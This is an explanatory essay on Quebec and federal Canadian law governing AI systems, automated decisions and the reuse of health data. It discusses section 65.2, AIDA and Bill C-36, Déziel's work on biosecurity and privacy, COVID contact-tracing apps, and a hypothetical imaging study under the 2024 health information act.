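The Criminal Code already provides for a general warrant, which lets a judge authorise an investigative technique that no other provision covers. But police need that warrant only if the technique would otherwise be an unreasonable search, and it is debatable whether scanning faces in a public square qualifies. A specific warrant would settle the point before police used the technology. Quebec could restrict its own police forces but could not create a new criminal warrant. As Benyekhlef and Lefebvre explain, the provinces are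 responsible for the administration of justice, while only the federal Parliament can legislate on criminal law.

### Regulating data or regulating systems

Facial recognition uses information about identifiable people, but several respondents to the CAI's consultation pointed out that a system can also endanger people when it no longer uses personal information after its training. For example, a city's software might rank streets for repair by the number of complaints about each one. If residents of wealthier districts complained more, their streets would come first. Section 65.2 would give residents of the poorer districts no rights, because the city would have used only totals and made no decision about a natural person.

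A law about AI systems could require someone to test the software before the city used it. The federal government tried to pass one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), as part of Bill C-27. According to *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*, an analysis by the law firm WeirFoulds, AIDA would have applied to "high-impact" systems and required risk assessments, measures against bias and public reporting. It would also have allowed the minister to issue orders and created offences specific to AI.

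AIDA as tabled left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so Parliament could not know which systems it would regulate. The bill also rested on federal power over international and interprovincial trade, so it was poorly suited to controlling how a Quebec ministry used its own software. The government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022, and the bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025.

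Déziel did not mention AIDA in the January 2023 interview, although the bill was then before Parliament, and his view of it is unknown. He praised Law 25, but this does not mean he thought privacy law was enough to regulate AI.

The CAI argued that legal definitions of AI date quickly and can be too broad or too narrow, so it preferred to use privacy law to regulate activities, such as profiling, and their effects. Privacy law also gives a person like Amina rights that she can use herself, whereas AIDA relied mainly on duties that the government would enforce. Neither advantage helps the residents with the unrepaired streets. The CAI partly conceded this point in 2020, when it recommended that organisations assess an automated decision system's impact on all fundamental rights, not only privacy. Even so, a privacy statute applies only when personal information is involved. A legislature that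 wants to cover other harms needs a second law, though it could limit that law to defined uses instead of defining AI.

### The law in late 2026

The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (CAI) has since moved some way towards regulating systems. In its 2026 five-year report, it wrote that procedural safeguards tend to make an organisation's handling of data legitimate without limiting it much in substance. It suggested considering outright bans on some practices, and controls on technologies before they reach users, modelled on product-safety law. The CAI wants the government to organise a broad public debate on these ideas, possibly through a special commission. These measures would still cover only technologies that involve personal information.

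The CAI's more immediate proposals would strengthen Law 25. It wants the law to treat inferring personal information as a form of collection, so that organisations would have to inform people about it. It also suggested widening the definition of personal information beyond data that identify someone, which could bring some algorithmic groups within the law. It would require an algorithmic impact analysis for AI systems used for automated decisions, as it had proposed in 2020, and make failing to carry out a required privacy impact assessment a specific violation. None of its recommendations on personal information would change the word "exclusively".

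That omission matters for the state's own software. In a July 2026 brief to Quebec's ombudsman, Nantel and colleagues reported that a public inventory listed 258 algorithms in the provincial administration. Déziel did not co-write the brief or serve as one of its scientific reviewers. One tool supports efforts to keep students from dropping out. Another helps the Public Curator, who protects people unable to manage their own affairs, select files for examination. Revenu Québec uses one to detect and rank files at risk of tax non-compliance. From these descriptions, the tools appear to help officials decide, and section 65.2 probably does not cover most such uses. A taxpayer whose file the software ranks first could go through a whole audit without learning why it began.

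The inventory is therefore a useful safeguard, because the public can use it to learn about tools that do not trigger individual notice. The CAI wants the law to specify what public bodies must disclose about each system and to guarantee a central register. It suggested using the existing regulation on the publication of documents, which covers only 7% of the public bodies subject to the access law. The register would be seriously incomplete unless the government accepted the CAI's separate recommendation to extend that regulation to all these bodies. Public trust is limited in any case. Nantel and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which almost 45% of respondents did not favour the Quebec government's use of AI.

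No federal bill has replaced AIDA. The Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June as part of its national AI strategy, but the bill concerns privacy and consumer data. It would replace the main part of PIPEDA, the federal private-sector privacy law. Ottawa now plans to deal with AI through narrower laws, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). One of them, Bill C-34, covers social media and AI chatbots (Droit-inc, *Réformes majeures aux lois fédérales régissant la protection de la vie privée*, 2026). C-36 had reached only second reading by the summer and was still pending in September, when Rijo (2026) reported on the new session in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*.

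C-36 would go further than Quebec's law on automated decisions in one respect. Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* notes that the bill covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment. On request, an organisation would have to explain a prediction, recommendation or decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. The clerk's approvals and the caseworker's score would both meet that description if a business covered by the bill used such systems.

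The difference could produce odd results in Quebec, where banks fall under federal privacy law and credit unions follow the provincial act. Suppose a bank and a credit union in Montreal use the same software to score loan applicants, and a loan officer at each seriously considers the score before refusing a loan. If Parliament passes C-36 in this form, the bank's customer could demand an explanation of the score, but the credit union's customer could not do so under section 12.1, because a human made the decision.

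## Health data, research and the pandemic

Patients cannot easily withhold information from a doctor, because a doctor who does not know about an old infection or a drug habit may give them the wrong treatment. Health records are therefore sensitive and unusually complete, and their completeness makes them valuable for other purposes. A chest scan taken in 2015 to check for pneumonia can now help train a program that looks for tumours. Nobody asked the patient about that use, because the program did not exist at the time. Researchers need thousands of scans to train such a program. If they use only the scans of people who answer a letter asking for consent, they may end up with too few elderly or very ill patients, and the program may work badly for those groups.

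### Privacy in an age of biosecurity

Déziel began working on health data by studying epidemics. According to the Canada Research Chair in Collaborative Culture in Health Law and Policy, his thesis was titled "La protection de la vie privée au temps de la biosécurité" and earned the mention "exceptional". In May 2018 he published a book with almost the same title, but with "personal health information" in place of "privacy". The book came out four years after the thesis, so the two may differ in detail. LexisNexis Canada (2020) included the book's second chapter in a free legal guide to the coronavirus.

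In the book, biosecurity means protecting human populations from bioterrorism and epidemics of infectious disease. Global travel and trade had made epidemics more threatening, and after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, governments increasingly treated public health as a matter of national security.

This shift changes the purpose of medical information. A doctor asks about a cough to treat it, while a health agency combines the answer with thousands of others to spot an unusual rise in coughs. Déziel's main example is syndromic surveillance, which looks for signs of an outbreak before laboratories confirm any diagnosis. The risks he examines include excessive collection, collection without the patient's consent, re-identification, and secondary use, which he calls "informational recycling".

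Déziel's legal concern is that Canadian courts give national security exceptional status. Section 7 of the Charter protects life, liberty and security of the person, and the state may limit these rights only in line with the principles of fundamental justice. If a measure fails that test, the government can still try to justify it under section 1 by showing, among other things, that it restricts the right as little as possible. Such attempts rarely succeed. Déziel found one health case, from 2002, in which an Ontario court let a hospital keep detaining Deakin, a contagious tuberculosis patient who had run away several times. The judge held that the detention breached section 7 but was justified under section 1.

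In *Charkaoui*, however, the Supreme Court accepted that section 7 may protect people less fully where national security is at stake. The government can then win at the first stage without having to show that it restricted the right as little as possible. Déziel points out that permanent surveillance for outbreaks that may never happen can therefore face an easier test than a temporary measure against a real one, and he thinks it should be the other way round. It is uncertain how far the reasoning extends to medical records, because *Charkaoui* concerned the detention of non-citizens under security certificates.

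### Why he thinks privacy helps surveillance

Déziel borrows two models from the American scholars Sam Berger and Jonathan Moreno. In the coercive model, the state relies on tools such as quarantine, forced vaccination and intrusive surveillance, and justifies them by their benefit to the population. In the cooperative model, the state protects individual rights so that people trust it and follow its advice voluntarily. Berger and Moreno present these as ideal types that real governments mix. Déziel concludes that Canada leans towards coercion, and he defends the cooperative approach.

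One of his reasons is moral. Drawing on Kant, he argues that the state should not treat a person merely as a means to other people's health. The other reason is practical, because surveillance depends on what patients tell their doctors. Suppose a system raises an alarm when a city's clinics record 50 cases of an unusual fever in a day. If 60 people have the fever but 12 do not mention it because they fear that the authorities will see their files, the clinics record 48 cases and the system raises no alarm. On this view, confidentiality makes surveillance work better, so the usual image of a balance between privacy and security is misleading.

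The practical argument is plausible but needs evidence on how patients behave, and the chapter relies mostly on other scholars' predictions that coercion will drive people away. Provinces already require doctors to report certain infections, so some compulsion seems compatible with a working health system. The argument also assumes that patients know or suspect what happens to their files. A government that kept its surveillance secret might lose no trust until someone found out. Only the moral argument rules out secret surveillance from the start.

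Déziel limits his conclusions to detecting epidemics. He accepts that the state may be able to justify harsher measures once an outbreak has become an emergency, if they are temporary. He wants the ordinary privacy rules to apply to permanent surveillance, without a special exemption for security. The last chapter of his book considers de-identified data, data-sharing agreements and continuous oversight.

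### Contact-tracing apps

The COVID-19 pandemic was the kind of emergency Déziel had set aside, but governments still needed people's trust to get them to install tracing apps. *Recension des solutions technologiques développées dans le monde* (Mondin and de Marcellis-Warin, 2020), an Obvia review to which Déziel contributed, catalogued more than 140 technological tools in over 50 countries. Some were coercive. In Poland, health authorities could demand, without warning, a geolocated photograph to check that a person was at home.

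Mila, a Montreal AI institute, proposed a Canadian app called COVI in May 2020. It would have used machine learning to estimate a user's risk of infection from their symptoms, existing illnesses, occupation and record of encounters. *Analyse sur l'application de notification de contacts COVI* (Langlois, 2020) presented a collective assessment of the app by Obvia. Déziel was one of 15 contributors, so the conditions in it come from the group and not from him alone.

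First, the group asked whether such an app would bring a real public-health benefit. There was reason to doubt it, since Australia's app had reportedly helped identify one person in almost a month, and the product lead for Singapore's app said that no Bluetooth system was ready to replace human contact tracers. Second, the group wanted the people affected to help design the app and explain what they needed and feared. Yoshua Bengio, who led the COVI project, replied that federal departments and public health authorities had been involved. This only partly met the second condition, because officials cannot speak for everyone who would use the app. Bengio also acknowledged that COVI's predicted advantages came from simulations and still needed a real trial.

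Ottawa chose a simpler tool, COVID Alert. According to Gambs, in *Applications traçage de contact*, Health Canada and the Canadian Digital Service built it from a competing project, COVID Shield, and it went online on 31 July 2020. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. A user who tested positive could enter a one-time key, and the app then warned users whose phones had been close by. It did not use symptoms or medical history to predict anyone's risk. Quebec did not adopt the app at first. The Gouvernement du Québec said it would be ready to use an app if a second wave came, and described a voluntary, anonymous one that would work without GPS or facial recognition. It approved COVID Alert in October.

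COVID Alert suited the cooperative model well because people could refuse it and it collected very little data. It did less to meet the group's demand for a proven benefit. The app could register an encounter only if both people used it. If half the population used it and people mixed at random, it would register about a quarter of encounters, and if one person in five used it, only 4%. Because the app was anonymous, officials would also have struggled to learn how many infections it had prevented. Déziel has no known published comment of his own on the app.

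### Research without consent

Déziel also made his argument about trust in a 2019 talk on research data. He said that scientific research is a valid reason to bypass consent, but he disagreed with treating research data as a public good like national defence, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. He argued that if one team misuses personal information, people may stop trusting researchers in general, and every other team then gets poorer data. He compared this to pollution of a shared resource. In his view, anyone may therefore ask for access, but someone has to control the terms.

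At that time, a researcher who wanted identifiable records from a Quebec public body without consent needed authorisation from the CAI. The CAI had to be satisfied that the use was not frivolous, that the research could not succeed without identifiable information, and that the researcher would keep it confidential. European law was more permissive. The slides quote a recital of the General Data Protection Regulation under which reuse for scientific research should count as compatible with the original purpose.

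Many researchers disliked the Quebec system. In his 2026 slides, Déziel joked that they saw the law as a big bad wolf that would eat research. Reform was already under way in January 2023, when he told ULaval nouvelles that Quebec should soon adopt a law specific to health data. The National Assembly passed the Act respecting health and social services information that spring, and it took effect in July 2024. Déziel presents the Act as part of a new view of privacy that no longer treats access and protection as opposed. He had called for the same change in his book, in the context of epidemics.

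The act covers health and social services bodies, the people who provide care and authorised researchers working on approved projects. Consent remains the general principle, but section 38 lets caregivers see the information they need without asking the patient first. Caregivers must judge whether they need it, and a register tracks communications of information. Déziel describes this as easier access with more responsibility.

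### An imaging study, step by step

Suppose Léa, a university computer scientist with no hospital post, wants 20,000 chest scans and each patient's later diagnosis from three hospitals to train a program that detects lung tumours. Her project fits the act's definition of research, which covers structured studies that aim to develop knowledge, including for innovation.

A research ethics board must review the project. The national ethics policy, which Déziel quoted in its 2014 version, sets six conditions for the secondary use of identifiable information without consent.

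| Condition | Léa's study |
|---|---|
| Identifiable information is essential | She must match scans to diagnoses; if the hospitals can do this and send her files that identify nobody, she does not meet the condition and should use those files |
| The use is unlikely to harm the patients | A leak could reveal a cancer diagnosis, so this depends on security |
| She takes suitable measures to protect privacy | For example, a secure server and access for a few named staff |
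| She respects preferences that patients have already expressed | She leaves out anyone known to have refused research use |
| Asking for consent is impossible or impracticable | Plausible for 20,000 old files, but much less so for 200 recent patients |
| She has any other permission she needs | This includes authorisation under the health information act |

Léa would therefore need the authorisation as well as ethics approval, and she would request it from Santé Québec, the state corporation that runs the public health network. The government designated Santé Québec as the research access centre in August 2024 and chose two university hospital centres, the CHU de Québec and the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal, to assist it. The CHU de Québec research centre lists Déziel as a university researcher in population health.

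The ethics conditions protect the patients whose scans Léa uses, but they do little for the people the program will later assess. If the program misses tumours in a group with few scans in the training data, members of that group may be harmed even though nobody misused their records. In 2019 Déziel called this kind of gap an individualist bias and listed it among the limits of individual control.

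The condition about preferences also has a gap, because most patients have never told a hospital what they think about research, so a board has no individual wishes to respect. Déziel's research aims to study what people expect, which could help a board judge what patients would accept, although a majority's view cannot show that a particular patient would agree. Judging by their titles, none of the five publications on his CIFAR page appears to be a survey of patients. The page also gives no method or findings for the health imaging network, which works in the same field as Léa. The closest publication it lists is his 2021 protocol with Sirois, Khoury and Durand for using AI to study polypharmacy, the use of several medicines at once. A protocol sets out how researchers plan to analyse data and does not report results.

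It is too early to tell whether the new act will speed up studies like Léa's. In its 2026 report, the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec called the act a revolution for the health sector but said that not everything was in place for it to achieve its aims, and recommended changes to make it easier to apply. In his slides, Déziel announced a day of discussion in March 2026 on the act's effectiveness and described the act's fit with the law on the Institut de la statistique du Québec as complicated. The institute also supplies data to researchers, so a team combining that data with hospital scans might have to satisfy two sets of rules.
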